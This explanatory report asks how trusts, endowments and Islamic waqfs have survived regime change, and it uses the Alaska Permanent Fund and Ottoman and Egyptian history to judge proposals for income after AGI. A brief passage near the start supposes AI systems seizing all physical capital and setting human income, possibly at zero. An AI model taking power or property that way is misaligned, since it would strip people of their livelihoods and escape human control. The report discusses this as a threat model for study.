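# How long resource commitments to humans can outlast regime change

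## What a resource commitment is and how it can fail

A resource commitment is wealth or income that someone sets aside for a named group or purpose, on terms meant to bind whoever holds power later. Monastic lands, Islamic charitable endowments, family trusts and state pensions are examples. Artificial intelligence has drawn new attention to the idea. If AI systems and robots come to do most work, income will flow mainly to their owners, and people who now live on wages will need another claim on what the economy produces. Current proposals include a universal basic income (a regular cash payment to everyone) and public funds that hold company shares on citizens' behalf.

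Later power-holders may have no reason to keep a government's promise to give its people a share of that wealth. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) describes a common worry that a basic income rests on a "fragile equilibrium", in which the state keeps supporting citizens whose labor has lost most of its value. In *Give AIs a stake in the future*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues more broadly that once AIs outcompete people economically, humanity's whole stake in the future depends on today's laws, contracts and property rights surviving.

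In this report, regime change means the replacement of the people or rules that enforce property rights, whether by conquest, revolution, reform or a shift of power to AI systems. Older resource commitments have already been through upheavals of this general kind.

### The parts of a commitment

The Harbor Fund is an invented example of a resource commitment. A rich resident of a port city transfers $10 billion of company shares to five people, under a deed that requires them to divide the income equally among the city's 200,000 residents every year, forever. The shares yield 4 percent, so each resident receives $2,000 a year. The donor is the founder (lawyers often say "settlor"), the five managers are trustees, and the residents are beneficiaries. The fund is a trust, an arrangement in which trustees hold property for beneficiaries or a purpose on terms set by a founder. It is also an endowment,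 which is property whose income pays for a lasting purpose.

The Hague Trusts Convention of 1985, which Britain adopted through the *Recognition of Trusts Act 1987*, gives trusts an agreed international definition. Under Article 2, the assets form a separate fund outside the trustee's estate, and the trustee must manage them on the trust's terms and account for how they do it. If a Harbor Fund trustee goes bankrupt or divorces, the trustee's creditors or spouse cannot claim the shares. The Convention gives much less protection against governments. Article 18 lets courts set its rules aside where they plainly conflict with public policy, and all its safeguards depend on a court willing to enforce them.

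The same vocabulary extends beyond English law. In its *Note on the application and interpretation of Article 2* (2026), HCCH, the intergovernmental body behind the Convention, includes foundations and waqfs among the institutions that may meet the definition. A waqf is an endowment under Islamic law, meant to last forever and never to be sold or given away.

Some commitments have no property behind them. Suppose that, alongside the Harbor Fund, the national government passes a law promising each resident a further $1,000 a year out of taxes. Residents now expect $3,000 a year, of which $2,000 is backed by the fund's shares and $1,000 depends on future legislatures keeping the law. Trammell and Ho make a similar distinction when they rank proposals for the AI era by how much control citizens have over the capital that pays them. A basic income gives citizens little control, a state-owned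 fund gives somewhat more, and personally owned shares give more again, since dividends then reach the owner without passing through the state.

### Three kinds of upheaval

A change of human rulers is the familiar danger. New rulers have their own debts, allies and beliefs, and may be tempted to seize a large endowment. But they still need the population. A conqueror who seized an endowment's farmland still needed people to farm it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) points out that states have always drawn labor, taxes and soldiers from their citizens, and that even totalitarian governments need people to staff the security forces.

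In another case, human rulers stay in place but no longer need most people's labor or taxes. Kulveit and colleagues describe how AI could bring this about. Revenue would come from AI profits, automated police and armies would follow orders that human ones might refuse, and machines would draft and interpret much of the law. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that powerful organizations look after ordinary people because those people bring in money or can threaten the organizations' hold on power, and that labor-replacing AI removes the financial incentive.

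Oil states offer a partial test, since their rulers can live on oil income. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, each then had a single autocrat for decades, and their resource income per head was similar, at slightly above $8,000 from 1995 to 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell from 263 to 109 over the same period. Child and infant deaths are not exactly comparable, but the rate fell proportionally much further in Oman.

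Eibl and Hertog argue that the gap arises because oil rulers spend on the public when they fear that an organized mass movement will take over the central government. Their cross-country statistical tests support this. In oil states that faced such a movement, secondary school enrollment over the following 15 years was 15 percentage points higher than in oil states that did not. Separatist revolts had no comparable effect.

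So rulers who don't need taxpayers sometimes pay for welfare anyway, but it is disputed whether they would keep doing so. Drago and Laine object that a regime can withdraw concessions once the threat of revolt has passed, and that AI surveillance and cheap drones would make revolt much harder. Eibl and Hertog expect welfare programs to last once they exist, partly because cutting them would give the opposition a cause to rally around. But that deters rulers only if they fear the opposition, and Drago and Laine expect AI to make the opposition weaker.

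Norway is the encouraging exception. Its oil fund holds more than $300,000 per citizen, but Norway was a stable democracy with a capable civil service well before it found oil. Trammell and Ho add that nearly every rich country already makes large transfers to the old, the disabled and the destitute, whose labor earns little. This is a fair point against fatalism, but it is limited because pensioners vote and the workers who support them expect to grow old themselves.

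In the remaining kind of upheaval, decisions pass to AI systems. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) sketches two versions. In one, AI systems respect human property but build up their own capital, and the human share of the economy shrinks toward zero. In the other, they take all physical capital and decide how much income humans receive, which could be zero. Whether AI systems would have reasons to honor human property is contested. Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, thinks they would if they held property under the same law as humans.

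Every past regime change left humans in power, so there is no precedent for government by AI. Oil states offer some evidence about rulers who do not need taxpayers, but even those rulers needed human soldiers and officials. Past cases can still show where commitments are weak, because trustees' temptations and the arithmetic of fixed payments do not depend on who governs, but they cannot show what a new kind of power-holder would want. Kulveit and colleagues note that even the worst past regimes relied on people, which gave people some influence and tended to bring down governments that could not meet basic needs. Past survival rates may therefore be too optimistic for commitments under AI. However, Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, think it may be much easier to bind an AI to a fixed policy than a human being.

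### Five ways to fail

The Harbor Fund can come to grief by several routes, and only one of them involves a seizure.

Expropriation is the taking of property by a state or another power, with or without compensation. For example, a revolutionary government might order the trustees to transfer the $10 billion of shares to the treasury. It might pay nothing, or it might hand over government bonds of equal value, in which case the residents would have only the new government's promise to pay in place of their claim on the shares.

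In capture, the fund survives, but managers, officials or a faction gain control of it and use it for their own benefit. Suppose a new mayor wins the right to appoint the trustees, and the appointees hire friendly firms that charge 3 percent of assets a year. Those fees take $300 million of the fund's $400 million annual income, so each resident's check drops from $2,000 to $500, even though the fund still owns every share it started with.

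Purpose drift is a gradual move away from what the founder intended, and it can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. For example, one generation of trustees of a fund set up to pay residents cash might decide that schools would help them more. The next might add harbor repairs, and the one after that a power station, since the whole city uses electricity. There is a decent argument for each step. But after sixty years, residents might not have received a check in decades, even though the fund's annual report still honors the founder.

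Erosion is the loss of a commitment's real value through inflation, fees, poor investment or slower growth than the economy around it. Growiec and colleagues observe that a basic income fixed in money terms would soon become irrelevant in a growing economy. Protection against inflation does not cure this. If a payment starts as a share *s* of average income and grows at rate *p* a year while average income grows at rate *g*, then after *t* years its share is

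*s* × ((1 + *p*) / (1 + *g*))^*t*

With an average income of $50,000, the Harbor Fund's $2,000 payment starts at 4 percent of income. If the payment only keeps pace with prices and real incomes grow by 2 percent a year, it will be worth 2.7 percent of average income after 20 years. If AI raises real income growth to 20 percent a year, an assumption chosen only for illustration, it will be worth 0.1 percent after 20 years. At 2 percent growth, the same decline would take about 184 years.

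A resident's $2,000 may still buy the same manufactured goods it always did. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI systems could outbid people for land and energy, until even necessities become hard to afford.

Founders can act in advance to limit erosion. Growiec and colleagues suggest tying payments to total output or to the capital stock, but expect capital owners to lobby for slower increases. A trust that holds shares in growing businesses needs no such rule, provided the trustees choose the right shares and reinvest enough of the return. Trammell and Patel expect returns after full automation to be far above the 5 percent of assets that American foundations must spend each year, so endowments that spend slowly would grow faster than everyone else's wealth.

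Repudiation is the refusal to make a promised payment. For example, the legislature could repeal the law behind the extra $1,000, or keep the law but vote no money for it. Neither involves taking property, because there is none to take. A resident can sue a trustee who breaks the deed, but usually has little recourse against a legislature that changes its statute.

### Four tests of survival

A commitment can survive in name while its beneficiaries lose everything, as the Harbor Fund's residents do under purpose drift. Four separate tests of survival therefore apply to every case that follows. Does the legal body still exist? Does it, or a lawful successor, still hold the assets or their value? Does the money still serve the founder's purpose? Do the intended beneficiaries still receive what the founder meant them to have, both in purchasing power and relative to the incomes around them?

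For the Harbor Fund they give these results:

| What happens | Legal body | Assets | Purpose | Residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expropriation, no compensation | Gone | Gone | Ended | Lose the $2,000 |
| Expropriation, but the new state pays the same sum | Gone | Gone | Continues | Keep $2,000, now only as a promise |
| Capture | Intact | Intact | On paper only | Receive $500 |
| Purpose drift | Intact | Intact | Changed | Receive no checks |
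| Erosion, 20 years at 20 percent growth | Intact | Intact | Unchanged | Receive $2,000, or 0.1 percent of average income |
| Repudiation of the state's promise | Intact | Intact | Unchanged | Keep $2,000, lose $1,000 |

A fund's survival doesn't determine whether its beneficiaries get paid. They are better off if a state absorbs the endowment but keeps paying them than if the fund keeps all its shares but someone else takes control and diverts the money.

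In Alaska, for example, voters amended the state constitution in 1976 to create the Alaska Permanent Fund, which receives at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties and similar revenues. The legislature may not spend the principal. Since 1982 every resident has received a yearly dividend from the returns. *From Oil Wells to Citizens' Wealth* (Kaznacheev, 2026) reports that the fund now holds more than $80 billion and that politicians long regarded the dividend as untouchable.

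In 2016, facing a budget deficit of several billion dollars, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the dividend money. Alaska's Supreme Court upheld the veto, ruling that the dividend "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs" (Peninsula Clarion, *Alaska Supreme Court upholds Walker's veto of PFD funds*). The constitution protected the fund's principal but not the dividend payment. Under a rule introduced in 2018, about 5 percent of the fund's average value goes to the state each year, and legislators divide it between public spending and dividends. The veto had already shown that politicians had discretion over the dividend, although Kaznacheev dates the return of that discretion to the 2018 rule.

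The 2025 dividend, at around $1,000, was the lowest in real terms in the program's history. Kaznacheev links the fall to declining oil production. But a 5 percent draw on the fund's $80 billion is $4 billion, or roughly $5,000 for each Alaskan, so the size of the check depended mostly on how the legislature divided the draw. The Permanent Fund easily passes the tests for legal body and assets. Its result on the purpose test is mixed, since much of the income now supports the ordinary budget. Beneficiaries still receive a dividend and also gain from public services and the absence of a state income tax, but the direct payment has shrunk while the fund has grown.

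## Islamic waqfs before 1800: how the law protected them and how people got around it

The law of waqfs, or Islamic endowments, was meant to protect both the principal and the use of the income, whereas Alaska's constitution protects only the principal of its fund. For about a thousand years, waqfs paid for most of the Middle East's mosques and nearly all of its soup kitchens, along with schools, inns, water fountains and at least one lighthouse. *The Provision of Public Goods under Islamic Law* (Kuran, 2001) cites an estimate that roughly 20,000 Ottoman waqfs were operating at the end of the eighteenth century, with a combined income equal to a third of the state's revenue.

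### How a waqf was made

In 1570 an Istanbul commoner named İskender endowed his house, which stood in an orchard. He kept the right to live there and take the orchard's income for life. After his death the house would pass to his wife, then to his children and their descendants. If the family died out, the imam of the neighborhood mosque would have the use of the property in return for reciting part of the Quran to the neighbors every day. *Keeping while Giving* (Adıgüzel and Kuran, 2024) takes this deed from a 1600 census of the city's waqfs.

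The founder of a waqf had to be a single living person, normally a Muslim, who owned the property outright. Classical law accepted only land and buildings, because coins are easy to spend or steal. The founder declared that the property would serve a named purpose forever. An oral declaration could be enough, but most founders used a written deed based on a notary's standard wording. An Islamic judge recorded the deed in the court register. The deed also appointed a manager, the mutawalli, who could be the founder, and usually set a rule for choosing successors. The local judge oversaw the manager and settled disputes, although judges generally watched charitable waqfs more closely than family ones.

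Once a property became a waqf, nobody could sell it, give it away or inherit it. The Quran does not mention waqfs, so jurists based this rule on reports about the Prophet Muhammad. In one of them he advises Umar, later the second caliph, to make a plot of land "not subject to sale, gift, or inheritance" and to give its revenue to the poor. Kuran questions whether such reports are authentic, since the earliest true waqfs seem to date from about a century after the birth of Islam.

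The manager had to follow the founder's instructions exactly, and ordinarily even the founder could not change the waqf's purpose later. If the founder assigned a farm to growing cabbages, the manager could not turn it into an apple orchard. When a purpose became impossible, the income went to the poor. Ottoman deeds usually listed changes that a manager could make, but unless the founder had provided otherwise, the manager could make only one set of them. Unlike a modern foundation, a waqf was not a legal person, so the manager went to court as an individual.

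### Why rulers hesitated to seize waqfs

Sultans regularly confiscated private fortunes, especially those of officials who had fallen from favor. In an emergency they had few alternatives, because their subjects did not trust them to repay loans. Seizing a waqf was politically riskier, because Muslims regarded endowed property as sacred and a ruler who took it could gain a reputation for impiety. Each ruler who left waqfs alone also made it harder for the next one to justify a seizure.

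Kuran interprets the waqf as an unspoken bargain between rulers and property owners. The owner got security for the endowed wealth, usually a tax reduction, and a way around Islamic inheritance law, which reserves two-thirds of an estate for relatives in fixed shares. In return, the owner paid for a public service, which kept the ruler's subjects content at no cost to the treasury. Economists call this a credible commitment device, an arrangement that makes a promise believable because breaking it would hurt whoever made it. High officials had a personal reason to keep the promise of security, because they founded waqfs too. A dynasty that lost power could expect to keep its endowments more easily than its private property.

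Some evidence suggests that family waqfs were more common where property was less safe, as we would expect if owners founded waqfs mainly to protect their property from confiscation. In seventeenth-century Bursa, where the state rarely expropriated anyone, only a small share of new waqfs were family waqfs. They were more popular in seventeenth-century Istanbul and nineteenth-century Egypt, when high officials ran an unusually high risk of confiscation and execution.

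Founders also seem to have given some of their wealth to the public in return for security. Kuran cites a study of eighteenth-century Ottoman waqfs in which only 7 percent served the founder's family alone, 75 percent served both the family and outsiders, and 18 percent were purely charitable. A rich man who founded no waqf gave the sultan a widely accepted excuse to take his wealth. More recent data from Istanbul suggest that the public received much less than these figures imply.

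### Who received the income

Adıgüzel and Kuran studied 2,394 deeds registered in Istanbul between 1453 and 1923. They excluded "state waqfs", the complexes endowed by sultans, their families and their top officials. Istanbul had only 447 state waqfs, compared with about 17,500 "regular" ones, but the state waqfs were far larger on average.

About two-thirds of the regular waqfs supported the founder or the founder's relatives as a primary purpose (the paper gives both 67.3 and 64.5 percent). At most 6.1 percent supported the poor, and even that overstates the help they received, because judges counted all clerics as "poor", including rich ones. Many deeds named the poor of Medina as the final beneficiaries if the family died out or the original purpose failed. They seldom received the money, because mismanagement and corruption often used it up before their turn came, and local elites took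 much of what did reach Medina.

These percentages count deeds rather than money, so one big charitable waqf could outweigh hundreds of small family ones. Deeds for land and buildings rarely give a value, so this is impossible to check for most waqfs. Cash waqfs, a later type in which the manager lent out money at interest, are an exception. Their founders assigned nearly three-quarters of the income to prayers, mainly for their own souls and those of their relatives. About a sixth went to living expenses for founders and their families, and less than 2 percent to the poor. If Istanbul's cash waqfs had spent everything on food, they could have fed at most 0.8 percent of the city's Muslims.

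State waqfs did more. By the late eighteenth century, charitable complexes in Istanbul fed up to 30,000 people a day in a city of about 700,000. But Adıgüzel and Kuran point out that the kitchens gave priority to scholars, dignitaries, travelers and the waqf's own staff, and that at many of them the poor ate only if food was left.

The Istanbul deeds partly support the shelter theory. Converts to Islam, whom many people distrusted, and women of good family outside the palace were more likely than ordinary men to reserve income for themselves. War years made no clear difference, although war increased the sultan's need for money and therefore the danger of confiscation. Adıgüzel and Kuran suggest that war also made people poorer, which may have canceled out the effect.

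The founders were also a broader group than Kuran first implied. In 2001 he wrote that members of the ruling class had founded 80 to 90 percent of waqfs in eighteenth-century Turkey. In the Istanbul sample, the ruling class founded about a third and commoners founded a quarter. The protection that officials wanted for their own families therefore also covered people like İskender, who had no political power.

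### Ways around the deed

A manager could change the property itself through istibdal, the exchange of an endowed asset for another asset or for money to buy one. Some founders authorized this in advance. The historian Miriam Hoexter found that the managers of an Algerian waqf for Mecca and Medina used such powers to enlarge its endowment between the seventeenth and nineteenth centuries. Without the founder's permission, some schools of Islamic law did not allow exchange, and others required a judge's approval. On the strictest view, a property had to stay in the waqf as long as it yielded anything at all.

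Exchanging a waqf's property at a fair price can save the waqf, for instance by replacing a failing farm with a busy shop. But if the valuation is falsified in the other party's favor, that party takes part of the endowment and has a judge's signature as proof that the deal was legal. Powerful buyers took advantage of this, including Barqūq, who ruled Egypt and Syria in the late fourteenth century and built up his own estates partly through exchanges of waqf property.

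A lease could transfer most of a property's value without a sale. In sixteenth-century Trabzon, on the Black Sea, managers let unproductive buildings on long, cheap leases so that tenants would improve them. Under the Ottoman double lease, or *icâreteyn*, the tenant paid a large sum at the start and a small rent afterwards for a tenancy that heirs could inherit. Suppose a burned-out shop would be worth 10,000 coins once rebuilt, and a tenant pays 9,000 now and 50 a year afterwards. The waqf can afford to rebuild the shop and still owns it on paper, but nearly all of its future value belongs to the tenant. Adıgüzel and Kuran describe these leases as the main means of privatizing waqf property. With the help of corrupt judges, private parties used them to strip waqfs of their most productive assets.

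Waqfs also lost income to managers' pay. In a family waqf the manager normally took 10 to 15 percent of the income. Some deeds let the manager keep whatever remained after all other expenses, which gave managers good reason to interpret the charitable duties narrowly.

Cash waqfs let people exploit a deed without breaking its terms. Judges in some Ottoman territories began to approve these waqfs around the 1400s, despite the Islamic ban on interest, and by the sixteenth century cash waqfs made up more than half of new Ottoman waqfs. Founders often fixed the interest rate. One eighteenth-century deed required the manager to lend at exactly 10 percent, and only to merchants in the town of Amasya.

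When market interest rates were higher than the rate set in a waqf's deed, its manager could keep the difference. In eighteenth-century Bursa, managers borrowed from their own waqfs and lent the money to moneylenders in Ankara and Istanbul. If the deed set a rate of 10 percent and the market paid 19 percent, about the average real rate in Istanbul at the time, a manager who borrowed 1,000 coins would make 90 a year. The waqf would still receive the 100 coins due under the deed, so its accounts would be in order. The economic historian Murat Çizakça found that only a fifth of cash waqfs lasted more than a century, which he attributes to their fixed rates.

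### Sultans short of money

The Mamluks, a military elite that ruled Egypt and Syria until 1517, paid their soldiers largely from the revenue of state land. From the late fourteenth century, more and more of this land passed into private hands and then into waqfs. By the early sixteenth century, waqfs held about 40 percent of Egypt's farmland. In 1379 Barqūq, then commander of the army, summoned religious scholars and demanded that they annul many recent deeds. *Waqfization in the late Mamluk Empire* (Fuess 2020) quotes his complaint that the endowments had weakened the Muslims' army.

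In June 1468, the small principality of Dulkadir crushed the army of a new sultan, Qāytbāy, near Aintab in what is now southern Turkey. Qāytbāy needed another army but had no money for it. *The Financial Reforms of Sultan Qāytbāy* (Igarashi 2009) describes how he called a council and proposed to confiscate both waqfs and private property. The religious scholars blocked the plan. In November he asked only for an extraordinary tax on the same properties, and they blocked that too.

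So Qāytbāy cut the state payroll. His officials called out the names of stipend holders in the courtyard of Cairo's Citadel and had them draw a bow to prove they were fit to fight. Those who failed, including many women, children and religious scholars, lost their stipends. The endowments survived that year intact, while people who depended on regular state payments lost their income. The Harbor Fund's $2,000 and the legislature's extra $1,000 differ in the same way.

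The scholars' victory did not last. In 1489 Qāytbāy collected two months' rent from the owners of private and waqf property in Cairo and neighboring Fustat, and in 1491 he collected five months' rent, or about 42 percent of a year's income, both times without taking title to the property.

Kuran counts at least six Mamluk rulers who tried to confiscate major waqfs in the two and a half centuries before 1517, mostly without success because judges resisted. He concludes that the state was much less likely to take waqfs than private assets. The events of 1468 support this less than they first appear to, because the scholars defended private property at the same time, and the later levies fell on both waqfs and private property.

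Mehmed II, the Ottoman sultan who conquered Constantinople in 1453, expropriated scores of waqfs in the 1470s to fund his army and building program, and converted hundreds of their villages into state property. The backlash influenced the succession struggle when he died in 1481. Mehmed's son Bayezid II then restored the confiscated lands to their former status, according to Kuran.

There may have been less to restore than this suggests. *Limits of the almighty*, which uses a tax register from the Anatolian province of Amasya, argues that Mehmed's reform targeted rights to collect revenue, not landholding, and that it changed little before it collapsed at his death. Evidence from one province cannot establish how much waqfs lost elsewhere. But on either account the sultan's death ended the policy, and the beneficiaries might have waited much longer if he had lived another twenty years.

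Rulers who wanted waqf property usually claimed that the founder had never owned it and so could not have endowed it, rather than attacking the institution itself. The claim was often plausible, because officials did use waqfs to launder land they had taken from the state or from other people.

The Ottoman conquest of Egypt in 1517 put many property titles in doubt. Sultan Selim I announced that he would recognize all existing waqfs and ordered local administrators "not to interfere" with them. *Shariʿa and Governance in Ottoman Egypt* (Atçıl and Markiewicz 2024) quotes a later scholar who marveled that Selim had spared even the endowment of his enemy, the Mamluk sultan al-Ghawri. The scholar was praising the Ottoman dynasty, but a new Ottoman legal code for Egypt confirmed the Mamluk waqfs again in 1525. Officials asked for proof of ownership, but many Mamluk records had disappeared. When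 owners could not produce documents, officials usually accepted the word of local witnesses.

A more serious challenge came around 1550, when the government in Istanbul ordered its governor to collect a land tax from waqfs that could take as much as 40 percent of a property's farm revenue. The empire's chief jurist, Ebussuud, justified the tax by arguing that past sultans had been entitled to sell state land but not the state's right to tax it, so buyers who later endowed the land had no tax exemption to pass on. He also held that a sultan could revoke endowments that an earlier ruler had made directly from state land.

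In reply, the Egyptian jurist Ibn Nujaym argued that such endowments were irrevocable. Another Egyptian jurist, al-Ghayti, argued that judges had ratified the waqfs when they were founded, and that a judge's decision was final. The governor consulted Egyptian scholars and settled on a compromise that accepted only some of their views. Egypt's waqfs had survived the conquest, but a generation later their income was subject to negotiation with the same state that had promised to leave them alone.

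### Did rigidity make confiscation easier?

Kuran argues that the strictness of waqf law eventually helped destroy the system. When trade routes or technology changed, managers could not legally move money to better uses, so services fell behind. The changes they made anyway were often of doubtful legality. Both problems reduced public respect for waqfs, which made them easier for governments to confiscate.

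Several historians think that waqfs were more adaptable than this. Ronald Jennings found that some founders in sixteenth-century Trabzon told managers to use their own judgment in business matters, and that courts there tolerated a wide range of adjustments. Haim Gerber describes a richly endowed seventeenth-century mosque whose congregation had moved away. A Palestinian jurist, asked whether its endowment could go to another mosque, answered that the law left room for individual interpretation, and did not base his answer on what the founder had wanted.

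Kuran accepts these cases but denies that they show the system was efficient. A manager who wanted to make a change needed an ambiguous deed or a cooperative judge, and risked a lawsuit from disappointed relatives. Court records don't include the changes that managers never attempted because of these obstacles and risks. This point is reasonable, but it makes his claim hard to test, since no number of flexible waqfs in the archives would count against it.

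The seizures before 1800 do little to support the link between rigidity and confiscation. Barqūq, Qāytbāy and Mehmed all wanted money for their armies, and would have wanted it however well the waqfs were run. Kuran's argument fits the nineteenth century better, when city residents wanted piped water and other services that separate waqfs with fixed budgets could hardly supply. Even then, Adıgüzel and Kuran list both rising budget deficits and the waqf's drawbacks as reasons for nationalization, and the two are difficult to separate.

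Cash waqfs offer a rough comparison. Their managers could move capital from one trade to another by making different loans, and the later nationalizations hardly touched them, as Kuran's theory would predict. But this may only mean that governments prefer to seize land, which is valuable and impossible to hide. Cash waqfs were also more easily lost in other ways, since bad loans and embezzlement could empty them. Discretion helps beneficiaries only if the people who exercise it are honest. Judges, for example, could approve ruinous leases as well as sensible exchanges.

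### Two waqfs that lasted for centuries

Hürrem, the wife of Süleyman the Magnificent, founded the Haseki Sultan complex in Jerusalem in 1552. She endowed it with 26 villages, 11 flour mills, two soap works, two bathhouses, a covered bazaar and several shops. The income supported a huge soup kitchen, a mosque and two hostels for pilgrims and travelers. The complex was still running in 1789, when its manager declined to hire a money changer because the 237-year-old deed did not provide for one.

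The complex passes the tests for legal body and purpose, and it must have kept enough of its assets to pay for the kitchen. It does worse on beneficiaries. The meals were for "the poor and the humble, the weak and the needy", but Adıgüzel and Kuran, citing research by the historian Oded Peri, note that the recipients came to include high local officials. The dynasty that founded the complex also ruled throughout those years and used its patronage to win support in Jerusalem. The complex's long life therefore shows that a waqf could outlast generations of managers, but it is little evidence of whether one could survive regime change. Al-Ghawri's endowment faced a harder test because it depended on its founder's enemies to honor it.

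Hagia Sophia in Istanbul also went through a change of regime. Mehmed II turned the former cathedral into a mosque and endowed it as a waqf. A 1934 decree under the Turkish Republic made it a museum. In July 2020 Turkey's high court overturned the decree, ruling that the state had no power to alter Mehmed's endowment (*Mehmed the Conqueror between Sulhi Kull and Prisca Theologia*), and the building became a mosque again. The court treated the waqf as still valid, and the building survived, so Hagia Sophia passes the first test and at least part of the second. It failed the tests for purpose and beneficiaries for 86 years before passing them again. The founder's deed was just as irrevocable throughout, but by 2020 Turkey had a government that wanted to enforce it.

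## Waqfs under modern states

Before 1800, a ruler who wanted money from waqfs usually taxed them or challenged a founder's title. After 1800, governments also took over the management of waqfs, so they controlled the income even where the property stayed endowed. Egyptian waqfs that had survived the Ottoman conquest lost their independence in this way by about 1950.

### Egypt

Muhammad Ali, who governed Egypt for the Ottomans from 1805 but ruled it as his own, surveyed its land in 1813–14. By then waqfs had removed at least a fifth of it from taxation. IslamicMarkets' *Waqf Crisis*, an extract from a history of Islamic foundations by Murat Çizakça, describes how the survey allowed officials to reclassify much of this waqf land as state property, which was taxable. Muhammad Ali later banned new waqfs, but the ban did not last. The Middle East Forum's *Did State Absorption of Religious Endowment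 Catalyze Political Islam?*, from an American advocacy group, adds that taking waqf land helped officials compile registers for conscription.

His grandson Ismail set up a waqf ministry, which took over many waqfs whose trustees did not meet the legal requirements for the post. Control of the ministry then became contested. After Britain occupied Egypt in 1882, the next ruler, Tawfiq, came to believe that the British were working through the ministry. In 1884 he replaced it with an office that answered to him. A later compromise restored the ministry but let the ruler choose the minister. Between 1945 and 1949 the ministry handed many waqfs to the royal household, including one that Ismail had founded.

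When army officers sent King Faruq into exile in July 1952, the ministry took back the charitable waqfs under royal control, with more than 100,000 feddans of land (a feddan is slightly more than an acre). Centralization had made the waqfs easier for one ruler to capture and for the next government to take over.

By that time politicians had been arguing about waqfs for a quarter century. In the early 1920s endowed land was growing by about 20,000 feddans a year, and some Egyptians feared that most of the country would end up in waqfs. Reformers concentrated on family waqfs. Beneficiaries constantly complained that managers were dishonest, high-handed and negligent, and that nobody could make them account for the money. Critics also pointed to derelict houses, neglected estates and heirs who had no reason to work.

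The government's memorandum on the Waqf Law of 1946 blamed the manager's position, arguing that people who manage property for others are rarely free from "greed, covetousness and negligence". It also objected that a perpetual family waqf restricted people not yet born, whose characters the founder could not have known.

Sheikh Muhammad Bakhit, a prominent religious scholar, replied that waqfs were vital to poor relief, education and health, and that without them many properties would have fallen to foreign moneylenders. Royalists defended the estates of the great families. The complaints of mismanagement are credible because they describe conduct similar to that of managers in Ottoman Bursa and Istanbul. But many of the complaints came from beneficiaries who would have gained if the property was divided, so they are weak evidence of how common mismanagement was.

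The 1946 law addressed the complaints fairly directly. It limited family waqfs to 60 years, though charitable waqfs could still last forever. It allowed beneficiaries to split a waqf and each manage a share. Managers had to produce receipts and make good any loss caused by serious neglect.

The military government went much further in September 1952, when Decree-Law 180 abolished every waqf that was not charitable. The property went to the current beneficiaries, or back to a living founder who had kept the right to revoke. If İskender's waqf had been Egyptian and still running in 1952, his living descendants would have received the house outright, and later generations and the neighborhood imam would have lost their claim to it.

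The abolition met little opposition, perhaps because the people best placed to object received the capital. Carrying it out was harder. Many deeds mixed family and charitable purposes without specifying the share for each, which led to a large number of lawsuits. Other estates had so many heirs that each share fell below the five-feddan minimum under the new land reform.

Charitable beneficiaries did worse. A 1953 law put the ministry in charge of all charitable waqfs except those still managed by their founders. It also allowed the minister to spend the waqfs' income on any purpose, whatever the deeds required. Opponents argued that this violated both the constitution's guarantee of property and the Islamic principle that a founder's conditions are as binding as sacred law. Supporters answered that many old deeds sent Egyptian money to causes in Turkey. That was a reason to redirect those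 waqfs, but the law was not limited to them.

Then, in July 1957, Law 152 transferred the farmland of charitable waqfs to the land reform authorities in return for government bonds. The Egyptian newspaper Watani puts the total waqf land at issue after the revolution at 500,000 feddans. In IslamicMarkets' *Cash Waqfs in Egypt*, Çizakça calls the transfer istibdal, or exchange, "on a massive scale". A state investment body received the principal of the bonds, and the former trustees were to receive interest and later a share of profits. Since most trustees had already handed their waqfs to the ministry, the state would mostly be paying interest to itself.

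The official aim was to give land to landless peasants. Çizakça is skeptical because the government auctioned waqf land in 1954 and 1955, so it went to whoever could pay the most.

### Turkey

Sultan Mahmud II created a waqf ministry in Istanbul in 1826, which gradually brought the empire's larger waqfs under central management. Deguilhem, in *Colonial States Claiming Waqf*, cites an 1867 report in which the French embassy welcomed a new Ottoman waqf law as a decisive step toward the disappearance of waqfs, which the embassy thought would serve French interests.

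The Turkish Republic abolished the ministry in 1924 and moved its work to a directorate of foundations. A 1926 law provided for the liquidation of waqfs, and Çizakça writes that a massive destruction of waqf property followed. The Foundations Law of 1935 replaced many private trustees with state officials and, according to the Middle East Forum, imposed standard accounts and regular audits.

In 1954 the Turkish government used the remaining capital of the country's cash waqfs to help found a state bank, VakıfBank. The money kept earning income from loans, as the founders had intended. But thousands of founders had each chosen a manager and a purpose for their fund, and the state now controlled the money as a single block of capital.

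The 1935 law had a delayed effect on the foundations of Turkey's Greek, Armenian and Jewish communities. It required all foundations to declare their property, which they did in 1936. Many minority foundations had no founding deed because sultans had created them by decree. In 1974 Turkey's highest appeals court ruled that their 1936 declarations counted as their charters. Since the declarations did not mention a right to acquire more property, the court held that the foundations had no such right.

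The state could then take buildings that churches, schools and hospitals had bought or inherited over nearly four decades. Some went to the treasury and others to the previous owners or their heirs. The European Court of Human Rights began ruling against Turkey in such cases in 2007. A 2008 law and a 2011 decree let the foundations reclaim some of the property and, in certain cases, seek compensation for property the state had already sold.

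Çizakça credits a 1967 law with a revival of Turkish foundations. The legal form therefore recovered within a few decades, but the recovery did little to help the beneficiaries of waqfs that the republic had already liquidated.

### How administration replaced the founder

France tried both open seizure and absorption. From 1844, colonial authorities in Algeria let long-term tenants of waqf property buy it, and from 1858 they let anyone buy it. In 1873 they placed all waqf property under French law. Religious scholars and families resisted fiercely. Deguilhem argues that this experience made the French more cautious in Syria, which they governed from 1920 to 1946 under a League of Nations mandate.

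One Syrian historian estimated that waqfs owned three-quarters of the urban property in nineteenth-century Damascus. In March 1921, barely a year into the mandate, the French set up a central waqf administration, and its first task was to register or re-register every waqf. Each manager had to produce the founding deed or a certified copy, proof of appointment, and papers for every later change to the property, management or beneficiaries. Anyone with incomplete papers now had to worry about the waqf's legal standing.

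Registration gave officials a list of waqf assets, and central management gave them authority over the managers. A Syrian religious leader headed the new administration, and presidents of the Islamic courts sat on its council, but the French High Commissioner appointed the head and could veto any decision. Religious scholars in Cairo had stopped Sultan Qāytbāy from confiscating waqfs in 1468. The French made organized resistance less likely by giving religious figures seats in the administration that was absorbing waqfs.

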